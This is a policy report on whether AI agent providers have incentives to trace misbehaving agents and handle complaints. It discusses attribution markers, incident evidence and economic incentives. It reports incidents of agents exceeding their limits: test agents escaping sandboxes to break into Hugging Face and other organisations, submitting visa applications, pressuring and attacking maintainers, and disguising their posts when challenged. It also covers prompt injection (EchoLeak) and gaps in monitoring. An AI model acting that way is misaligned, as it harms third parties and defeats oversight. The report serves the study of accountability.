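# Incentives for AI Agent Providers to Oversee Agents and Respond to Incidents

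## Who can stop a misbehaving AI agent, and how does a complaint reach them?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing websites, sending messages or running code, with limited human direction. Many of the most capable agents depend on a large language model that runs on another company's servers, and that company keeps records linking each request to an account. A company that hosts the whole agent, or only the model behind it, is the agent's provider. If the agent causes trouble for a stranger, the provider is often the only party that can find the responsible account and shut it off. But the provider earns money from that account and bears little of the harm, so it may spend too little on monitoring agents and answering complaints. The amount of work needed to handle a complaint, and who has to do it, depends on what evidence each party holds.

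### Four parties and what each can see

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's API (application programming interface, the channel through which programs request data from a service) and slows the service for everyone else. Suppose that a retailer runs the agent to follow its competitors' prices, and that the agent resends every failed query with no limit on retries. Nobody intends any harm, and the retailer may not even know about the fault, since some prices still arrive.

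| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The retailer running the agent | Its own instructions, settings and results | Stop the agent or fix its settings |
| Provider | The company hosting the model | Requests to the model, its answers, the times and the account | Warn the customer; slow, suspend or close the account |
| Service operator | The company running the API | Incoming traffic, its source addresses and any access keys | Limit or block the traffic; complain |
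| Affected party | The API's other users, and the API company itself | Slow or failed service | Complain |

The retailer could stop the flood quickly if it knew about it. The API company does know, but its tools are weak. It can block the IP addresses sending the traffic, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that these addresses change and that several users can share one. A block may therefore miss the agent and cut off other users. Access keys work better, because a company that issues one to each client can cancel the key behind the flood and write to whoever registered it. But a key identifies a client only to the service that issued it, and many websites provide data without requiring one. Blocking also protects only the service that does it, so the faulty loop keeps running and floods the next source of price data.

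The provider can stop the agent at its source but cannot see the harm. According to Chocron and colleagues, a company that hosts only the model sees the text going in and out, the time, the session and the account. It does not see the agent's tools or what the agent does to the outside world. The retailer's session is one among a great many, and in the logs it may look like a model helping with a failed query. The API company sees every query in the flood, but nothing in the traffic identifies the provider, let alone the account. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found this when an OpenAI test agent broke into its systems in 2026.

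Each organisation logs its own side, and nobody can join the records across the boundary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, calls this a "broken attribution chain". Members of a closed marketplace can repair the chain by agreeing to share an identity system, keep a common log that no member can alter unnoticed, and each sign the record of what their own agents did. The retailer and the API company have no agreement of any kind. Reid and colleagues add that on the open internet there may be no party with the standing to issue identities to agents, and that self-hosted agents have no issuer comparable to a commercial platform.

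The split is narrower where the provider hosts the whole agent. OpenAI's 2025 agent, Operator, used a browser that OpenAI supplied, so the company could obtain records of both the model's output and the agent's interactions with websites.

### Monitoring, and what a report adds

Providers already monitor their own systems, for instance by running automatic checks on model traffic to catch forbidden requests. This monitoring is continuous, uses data the provider already holds, and covers whatever the provider has decided to look for. Responding to reports is different work, because a report is a complaint or alert from outside about an agent's conduct. It arrives at a time the provider did not choose and carries evidence of harm that the provider's logs may lack. Chan and colleagues point out that many AI companies monitor their systems but may not see the effects of agents further downstream.

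Ongoing monitoring would probably not catch the price monitor. No single request looks dangerous, because misuse filters are not designed to flag text about the price of garden chairs. A jump in the account's volume might stand out, but providers also hope for heavy use from good customers. Monitoring is more useful where nobody complains, as in a scam whose victims do not know they are dealing with an agent.

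Incident response begins with getting the report to somebody who can act on it. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation ID to their feedback, which its staff can use to find the matching logs, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The API company has no conversation ID because it was never in the conversation. It could instead file a report with a public AI incident database run by a civil society group, but Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that no mechanism committed industry or government to respond to those reports.

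Next the provider has to verify that the flood happened and that the sender really is the company that runs the API. The best evidence at this point is the API company's server logs with exact times, samples of the queries, the source addresses and some measure of the slowdown. A provider has reason to be careful, since a false report could get a rival's account suspended, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents are becoming able to write convincing false reports. They suggest tying each report to a verified identity, which would help with invented complainants but less with real ones who are mistaken.

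Ezell and colleagues want a full incident report to include the exact version of the model and the system around it, the non-sensitive run settings, a description of each tool the agent used, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. An outsider cannot obtain much of this. The API company can describe its own API, but the provider and the retailer have to supply the rest, and the provider cannot begin until it knows which session to look at.

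### Tracing the account

The split in evidence causes the most difficulty for attribution, the step of linking an agent's observed action to an account. Many agents have no verifiable identity. Attribution would be easier if an agent presented an agent ID, an identifier linked to facts such as its provider and a contact for reports. Services could require this ID as a condition of access.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way round this that needs no ID. An authorised party puts a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, into content that the agent is about to read. If the agent passes the content to its model, the signal appears in the provider's logs alongside an account.

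1. The authorised party studies how the agent behaves, chooses a marker and places it. The price monitor returns again and again to the same API, so an invented product code in the API's replies would do.
2. It notes the time at which the agent fetched the marked content, and allows a margin on either side for queues and for clocks that disagree. It sends the marker and this narrow time window to every provider that takes part.
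3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those that contain the marker.
4. The provider warns, slows or suspends the matching account itself, or returns the match to the authorised party for investigation or legal process.

The provider runs the search itself, so the authorised party requesting it never sees unrelated customers' sessions. The amount of searching depends on how many sessions were running at the time in question, and hardly at all on the size of the whole archive. The authorised party might be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company, and it needs an authenticated relationship with the provider that others can audit. A small API company would probably have to go through a party that already has such a relationship.

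An exact string is enough when the customer is not trying to hide. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's responses. Markers usually fail because they never reach the model. An agent may summarise a page first or strip out its hidden text, and a voice agent may mishear a code. Good placement makes this less likely. When a language model extracted the content of web pages before the agent read them, the visible markers for which the paper shows results still got through more than 60% of the time.

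The price monitor could miss a marker in a single reply. It sends a million queries an hour, or about 280 a second, and a model is unlikely to read every reply at that rate. More probably, the agent wrote a script to fetch them. The API company would do better to mark many replies, or to put the marker in an error message, which an agent is more likely to look at.

All of this depends on the provider having kept a log. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a complaint takes five weeks to reach the right person, the provider may have no records left to search. The protocol also does not cover agents whose models run entirely on the customer's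 own machines, because no provider has a log of what they did.

### Why matches need checking

Some content does not preserve exact strings. In a phone call, for example, speech recognition may garble a code but leave the caller's mood and topic intact. Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content as markers in such cases. Any one property is common (many callers are angry), so the authorised party draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list and works them into the exchange. The provider runs a classifier over each session in the window and counts a match when the classifier detects at least *m* of the *k* properties.

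The choice of *k* and *m* involves a trade-off. Chocron and colleagues measured it on synthetic twelve-turn conversations, using a list of 30 properties and about 180,000 unmarked conversations to test for false matches. They ran a similar test on web pages. The last column below is calculated by multiplication.

| Content and setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | False candidates per 1,000 unrelated sessions |
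|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 3 of 5 properties | 96.4% | 1.5% | about 15 |
| Conversations, 6 of 9 properties | 79.0% | 0.20% | about 2 |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 properties | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 106 |
| Web pages, 5 of 5 properties | 86.3% | 2.0% | about 20 |

In a window that contains the offending conversation and 1,000 unrelated ones, the looser setting returns about 16 candidates, 15 of them from uninvolved customers. Its detection rate is 96%, but a given match has only about a one-in-sixteen chance of being the right one because unrelated conversations are so much more numerous. The stricter setting returns about three candidates but misses the offending conversation in roughly one search out of five.

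A large provider may have far more than 1,000 sessions in a window. With 100,000, the stricter setting would still produce about 200 false candidates. Ranking puts the more likely candidates first, and a second round with new markers would shorten the list, though a session that resembled the first markers may also resemble the new ones. The request also goes to every participating provider, so if the agent uses only one of them, any candidates the others find will be false. Real traffic is more varied than synthetic conversations, so the true rates could be better or worse than these.

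Somebody therefore has to open the candidate sessions and check whether the times fit the complaint and whether the agent was talking to that service at all. If each session takes ten minutes, reviewing 15 candidates for one complaint takes two and a half hours. Chocron and colleagues say that providers should review matches through their abuse-response or legal process before acting on them, and should set thresholds according to how much harm a false match would do. A mistaken warning email does little harm, whereas a mistaken suspension could take an innocent company's agents offline. The price monitor case takes less work to review, because a long random code is very unlikely to appear in anybody else's session by chance.

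### Stopping the harm and correcting the cause

Once the provider has found the right account, it can contain the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides the work by role: organisations that run AI systems disable the affected application, providers revoke access to the model or restrict what the agent can do, and the targets of an attack may need guidance on detection and attribution. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' vulnerabilities, lists more technical steps: revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its task queue and taking a snapshot of the environment it runs in.

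A provider that hosts only the model can cut the retailer's agent off from it, but a script the agent has already started on the retailer's server may keep sending queries. To get the script stopped, the provider needs up-to-date contact details for the retailer and someone there who answers. Calling the retailer might also be more proportionate than suspending its account, which could halt other agents that are working properly.

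Evidence needs saving before anyone starts repairs. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an agent, and most of the list would serve for an accident too. It includes:

- each tool the agent called, with the exact inputs and responses;
- everything it read from or wrote to memory;
- the identity and permissions under which it acted;
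- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task down to whichever agent carried it out.

Some of this material exists only while the agent is running. The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging rules apply, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these rules do not specify which fields to record for tool calls, memory or delegation. A company could therefore keep its logs for the full period and still lack the entry that explains the incident.

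The next steps are notice and correction. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which deals with incidents during AI companies' own security tests, gives an order that also suits other cases: preserving the evidence, contacting the affected parties, investigating the cause, and resuming only after testing the correction. In the example, the provider would tell the API company that it had found the source and stopped it. The API company would have to tell its other users, because the provider does not know who they are.

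Deciding how much the provider should reveal is harder, because the logs contain the retailer's prompts and perhaps personal data. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should log from the smaller part it should disclose, but leave open where to draw the line. Ezell and colleagues would include redacted logs in the report and keep complete logs for investigators who request them. The API company might then learn that a faulty retry loop was the cause, but not whose it was. That would be enough to close the complaint, but not to claim damages. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree on a joint plan for data leaks before one happens, but organisations with no prior relationship can't do this.

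Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups and match each with the records that could test it. System factors come from how developers built the agent. In this case, the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools, might lack a retry limit. Its logs and the record of recent changes would show this. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as an instruction to check prices "constantly" or an API that began refusing queries above a certain rate. An investigator needs the customer's prompts, the API's error codes and any documentation the agent had to check for these. Cognitive errors occur when the agent mishandles information, for example by overlooking a message that told it to slow down. The model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before acting, can reveal these errors, but they do not always reflect how the model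 reached its decision.

These records are kept in different places. If the retailer wrote the scaffolding and runs it on its own server, the provider does not have those logs and can only ask for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share such diagnostic data voluntarily, as many software makers do after a crash. When the cause is clear, *SoK* advises adding a permanent test based on the incident, so that a later version with the same fault fails before release. Chan and colleagues also discuss "rollbacks" that undo some harms, such as a bank voiding a mistaken payment. Compensation is the only remedy for hours of slow service, which cannot be rolled back.

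The affected party has few ways to check whether the correction was adequate. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal confidential data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could identify only the likely contributing factors from the public advisories, not why the agent had complied. They wrote that investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change records for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

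## How well do providers handle such incidents today?

The large AI providers appear to publish no figures on how quickly they answer complaints about agents. They do publish descriptions of their monitoring, counts of the accounts they close and, since July 2026, detailed reports of incidents in which agents reached systems they had no permission to use. In most of those incidents, a laboratory or an evaluator was itself running the agent, usually as a test. An organisation in that position can stop the agent at any time and has no paying customer to protect, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a complaint about the retailer's price monitor.

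### What providers offer and publish

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how eight of them deal with incidents. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed Chinese rules that require companies to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. Those rules mostly concern what a model produces, so they would not obviously help a company whose API an agent has flooded with requests.

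Some providers have response arrangements that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI told the Institute in a survey that it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. It said it could also withdraw a model version worldwide, and had done so within the past year after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai said it could do the same within 12 hours and had staff on duty around the clock. Withdrawing a model version affects everyone who uses it, but the price monitor case requires someone to investigate a single account. Neither company said how quickly it could do that.

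A stranger can at least report a problem to a provider. As of 2025, Anthropic's usage policy listed an email address for reporting harmful output, and OpenAI had a web form for reporting content. Both suit someone who has seen the model's output. The API company in the price-monitor example has seen only traffic and would first have to guess which provider to contact.

Providers publish most about deliberate misuse. The Institute listed eight reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025. They describe banned accounts and their tactics, such as phishing and election interference. Anthropic had published two such reports in 2025, along with a web page that counts banned accounts and appeals. Google had published one. The Institute found none about Meta's frontier models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any.

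These reports are good evidence that providers find and close harmful accounts. But each company chooses which cases to write up, and a count of bans leaves out complaints that led to no action, so readers cannot tell what share of complaints a provider acted on. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the agreement covers national security and public safety, so it would not apply to a badly configured shopping agent.

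Customers may struggle to monitor their own agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products by Staufer and colleagues, found that 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a rate limit. A retailer using one of these 12 might first learn that its agent was stuck in a loop when the bill arrived. Most of the 30 products also did not disclose by default that they were AI to the people they interacted with.

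An outsider judging a provider's response would want the median times from a complaint to a first reply and to containment, with serious cases counted separately. The share of complaints the provider upheld would also help, since a company can reply quickly by rejecting everything. The Institute's comparison has none of these figures for any of the eight companies. Researchers could produce some of them by running a harmless but annoying agent against their own website, reporting it as any member of the public would, and timing the reply.

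### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began as a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

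| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet against the rules and leave one another messages on an internal server | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The internal server fails; OpenAI takes it offline, cancels the agents' credentials and then resumes testing | OpenAI's security team and, from 6 July, the maker of the server software |
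| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, though nobody has named the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Neither company has made the connection |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security team |
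| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacts the company | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face contained the damage without the provider's help. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, all before it knew whose agents it was dealing with. It said in its disclosure that it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anybody can download, so it would have had to write to every provider to get an answer from one.

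OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began. Once the two companies compared records, making it took only a day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and it reported that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw that name or whether the staff who saw it recognised it. Each company had held part of the evidence for several days, and they had already been in touch about the incident on 17 July.

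The alert on 19 July concerned harm to OpenAI. After leaving Hugging Face's systems, the agents had returned to OpenAI's research network, and their activity there set off the alarm. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed in other companies' systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. A provider could also be slow to discover an attack by a customer's agent, because its security tools protect its own systems and an attack on a stranger's website may not touch those systems.

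OpenAI had earlier chances to act. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it already knew that agents were using the internal server to exchange messages and move through the network. Stopping that test might not have been enough, since OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July even after an outage and repairs. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one of its teams had seen the activity in May. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some early signals.

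Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it acted fast, even though this disrupted some of its own work. It blocked the test from running anywhere in the company on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The model was for internal research and had no customers, so nobody outside the company lost a service. Suspending the retailer would be a much smaller step technically, but the retailer might complain, demand a refund or move to another provider.

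Commercial AI providers' safety filters also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines. It did not argue against such filters, but it advised other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

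The public waited longer for the details. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what OpenAI left out of its first statement, including how it detected the breach, how long detection took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI gave most of the answers on 26 August, five weeks after that statement, and arguably had no legal duty to do so.

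In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

### Incidents that the testers found themselves

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found incidents that no outsider had reported. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, also had an incident that month.

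| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | The earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation took longer to reach |
| A Claude model breaks into a fourth organisation's system | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
| A Claude model submits 20 visa applications to the US State Department | One in May and 19 in August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October |
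| Agents in an AISI test target a real software project | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI, on 28 July | GitHub, the platform involved, before 4 August |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for the first row. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation.

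The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. Anthropic has published no evidence that any victim complained, so better complaint handling would probably not have helped. In one incident, a model put a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The registry's security system took the package down weeks or months before Anthropic knew about it.

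The first search also missed the January incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it was in a further set of test transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

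A provider can evidently search its records on a very large scale when it wants to, and it could do so here because it had kept the transcripts. Under Anthropic's 2025 default of deleting customers' data after 30 days, a customer's transcript from January would normally have been deleted by August unless the company had already flagged it.

The October disclosures concern milder conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other things, models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it notified each agency, but it does not name the organisations, partly at their request.

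Some of the details came from the recipients. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official for the 20 visa applications, none of which the department had processed, according to the official. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. Anthropic notified the State Department at least eight days after discovering the incidents, compared with three days for the July break-ins. The lower severity may explain the difference, though a false murder tip can waste detectives' time until someone corrects it. White House officials responded that such notice was "not optional". Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

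AISI was much quicker to notice its own incident. It had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models. AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

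According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, less than four days after the activity began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that the institute declared an incident and ended the tests. GitHub suspended the account that the agent had created, and worked with AISI to remove what it had posted and notify affected users.

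In this incident AISI was in the position of a customer, running agents on other companies' models. It raised the alarm itself and had every reason to cooperate, unlike a customer with something to hide. After a human reviewer challenged the agent, it edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. Anyone who plans to report an agent should therefore save a record of its actions before confronting it.

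### Agents with a customer behind them

Lowenstein Sandler points out that none of the incidents disclosed between 21 July and 4 August arose in ordinary commercial use. Providers might do better or worse in ordinary use than they did in these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off safeguards that customers' agents normally run with, and both say those safeguards would have detected or blocked the break-ins. Anthropic also thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way unless told to carry out an attack. But the safeguards are designed to catch hacking, and would probably do little about an agent that sends too many harmless requests.

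In other respects the tests were easier to handle than a customer's agent would be. The laboratories had records of both the model's output and the tools it used, whereas a provider that hosts only the model has records of just the output. They didn't have to decide whether to believe a stranger, and they could stop a test without breaking a contract. They also knew the public would blame them by name. When a customer's agent causes trouble, people may never learn which company's model it used.

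Three other cases did involve customers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent for espionage against about 30 organisations, and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic had detected the activity itself in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The response was thorough, but few companies would hesitate to drop such a customer, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a legitimate business whose agent is a nuisance to others.

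Outside evidence mattered more in the intrusions into Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, reported in February 2026 that an unknown attacker had used Claude to break into several of them over roughly a month from December 2025. Anthropic said that it had investigated the findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Gambit had unusually strong evidence because it could quote the attacker's prompts to Claude. A small website owner with only server logs would find it harder to get the same attention.

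The third case is closer to an everyday dispute. Also in February 2026, an agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's character. Nothing about the agent identified the person running it. That person came forward about a week later, still anonymously, and said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it did. A complaint to any one provider might have uncovered only part of this activity, and if that provider had closed the account, the agent could have continued with another company's model.

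## Why might a provider spend too little on responding?

When a customer's agent harms strangers, the harm is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Economists expect companies to spend too little on preventing such costs unless something makes them pay. Providers may also spend too little for several other reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the rest in place.

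### Why a good response may not pay

Suppose an agent that monitors prices floods a company's API with requests, costing the company perhaps thousands of dollars in lost sales and engineers' time. An hour of the provider's time would save the company more than that hour costs, but the provider decides whether to spend it and gains almost nothing from doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring AI developers, notes that people who would themselves suffer in an accident have a reason to be careful even if insurance pays for the damage. A provider lacks that reason when the accident would harm a third party.

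A complaint is also an accusation against one of the provider's paying customers. Internet access offers some evidence of how companies handle this conflict. Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, closed 32 accounts for copyright infringement over roughly two years, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills in the same period. These figures come from Sony and other music companies that sued Cox, and appear in the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox replied that its warnings and temporary suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. Both claims could be true, since a warning costs almost nothing but closing a paying account loses revenue, so a provider may take the cheap steps promptly and put off the expensive one. The comparison with unpaid bills is a little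 unfair to Cox, because closing an account that pays nothing loses no revenue, and an unpaid bill is easier to verify than an accusation.

Some proposed reforms would tie the provider more closely to its customer. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a legal duty of loyalty to users, because agents may favour the companies that run them, for example by steering shoppers towards a company's own products. But the retailer's agent could be loyal to the retailer and still flood the API, and such a duty might make a provider slower to suspend a customer when an outsider complains.

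Outsiders also have trouble telling a good response from a bad one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, and recorded which controls each clearly described. Thirty-seven clearly described records of the agent's actions, but only two did so for how to recover from a wrong action, and only one for how a person could challenge what an agent had done. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample probably makes the field look better than it is, although companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish. A business choosing between a provider that answers strangers within an hour and one that ignores them would struggle to see the difference, so the better provider would have higher costs and might win no extra customers.

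Checking a complaint costs money even if it is false, and software has made complaints very cheap to send. A company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, or more than 220 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 37 hours of staff time every day, and Cox received other companies' notices as well. A report about an agent may be harder to check than a copyright notice, which is fairly simple and gives an internet address and a time, because staff may have to search logs and judge whether the agent did anything wrong. A provider could save money by ignoring every report or automatically suspending every accused account, but ignoring reports leaves victims with the harm, and automatic suspension punishes innocent customers.

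Investigating an incident also creates records of what the provider knew and when, which an opponent can use in court. *Acting with AI* (2026), a legal analysis of harm done by agents, treats the full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and reasoning steps as the main evidence in each of its cases. In its case against Cox, Sony used statements in which employees complained about the notices and put subscription revenue first. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. A provider's lawyers might therefore conclude that staff should keep logs only briefly and write little down. It is unknown whether any AI provider has done so for this reason.

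Finally, rivals share the benefit when one provider responds well. If a provider removes its careless customers, websites may become more willing to admit all agents, including those of competitors that did nothing. The removed customers can also move to one of those competitors, as the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have done.

### What pushes the other way

Bad publicity can produce a quick response. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Amazon's Alexa suggested in 2021 that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. News outlets reported this, and Amazon quickly changed the software. In April 2025, a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, invented a rule limiting subscribers to one device. Many subscribers cancelled, and the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label replies written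 by AI. In both cases, the people affected were customers who knew which company to blame. In contrast, the API company does not know whose model is behind the flood, and few journalists would write about slow price data.

Fear of regulation and lawsuits also encourages care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A provider may want to show politicians that new rules are unnecessary. This pressure is probably strongest after a well-known incident and weak for the many small complaints politicians never hear about.

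Some tools protect both customers and third parties, which counters underspending more dependably. A limit on failed queries would reduce the load on the API and the retailer's bill, so the retailer should want one. The provider's interest is less clear if it charges by usage, because a runaway loop then earns it money until the customer notices.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much such customer demand would lead a provider to spend on safety. The model has one provider and several competing businesses that build on its AI. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then choose their own safety spending and compete for consumers. Accidents harm only the businesses, through lost reputation or penalties, but the provider still gains from preventing them because safer AI is worth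 more to a business and can earn a higher fee. Bargaining gives the provider only part of that extra value, so it may spend less than would be best for the market as a whole.

Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also leaves out harm to third parties, because it assumes that every accident harms one of the provider's business customers. If a provider may spend too little when accidents harm its paying customers, it has even less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

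Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic, arguing that existing technical and legal controls can contain much of the harm that other scholars fear from agents, provided that developers keep improving the training that aligns models with human values. Their case relies heavily on APIs, whose owners decide which requests to accept. In the price monitor example, a simple limit on queries per client could have stopped the flood without any help from the provider. Such a limit would do less for a maintainer whom an agent attacks in a blog post. The Hugging Face incident also showed that a capable agent can sometimes break through technical barriers.

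### Chan's case for relying mainly on private incentives

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asks which of the systems that agents need will come from companies without government help. Chan, who was also the first author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, sorts these systems by purpose.

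People are more likely to buy an agent they can control, so companies have strong reasons to build tools that help users do this, such as limited permissions, action previews, undo functions and monitoring for unauthorised behaviour. Chan also expects companies to build ways for agents and websites to interact, because websites want to avoid being flooded or spammed, and agents are more valuable to their users if websites let them in.

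Chan is less confident about systemic risks, meaning failures that spread across many organisations. For example, if several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all of their agents. Users seldom choose a product for its effect on such risks, so companies have weaker incentives to manage them. Concern for the whole industry's reputation may help, but the precedent from finance is discouraging. The United States created its financial stability council only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised the rules for halting share trading only after the 1987 crash.

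Even so, Chan concludes that only one gap clearly needs government action, the lack of a way for agents to present government-issued IDs that others can verify. Elsewhere, Chan says governments should monitor the situation, but "significant intervention" is not yet warranted. One reason is that intervention can also fail, since governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems and users may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance. Chan also acknowledges that companies do not always respond rationally to incentives.

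The analysis is about building tools, and complaints from non-customers do not fit neatly into any of its categories. One flooded API is not a systemic failure, but Chan's reason for expecting weak incentives in cases of systemic failure also applies when only one stranger is harmed. The retailer chooses a provider on price and quality, and is unlikely to ask how quickly the provider answers complaints about the retailer. The argument about websites is more encouraging for large ones, since a provider has good reason to listen to a big marketplace that could shut out all its agents. A volunteer maintainer or a small API company lacks that power, so a provider's incentive to respond may depend more on who is complaining than on how much harm the agent has done.

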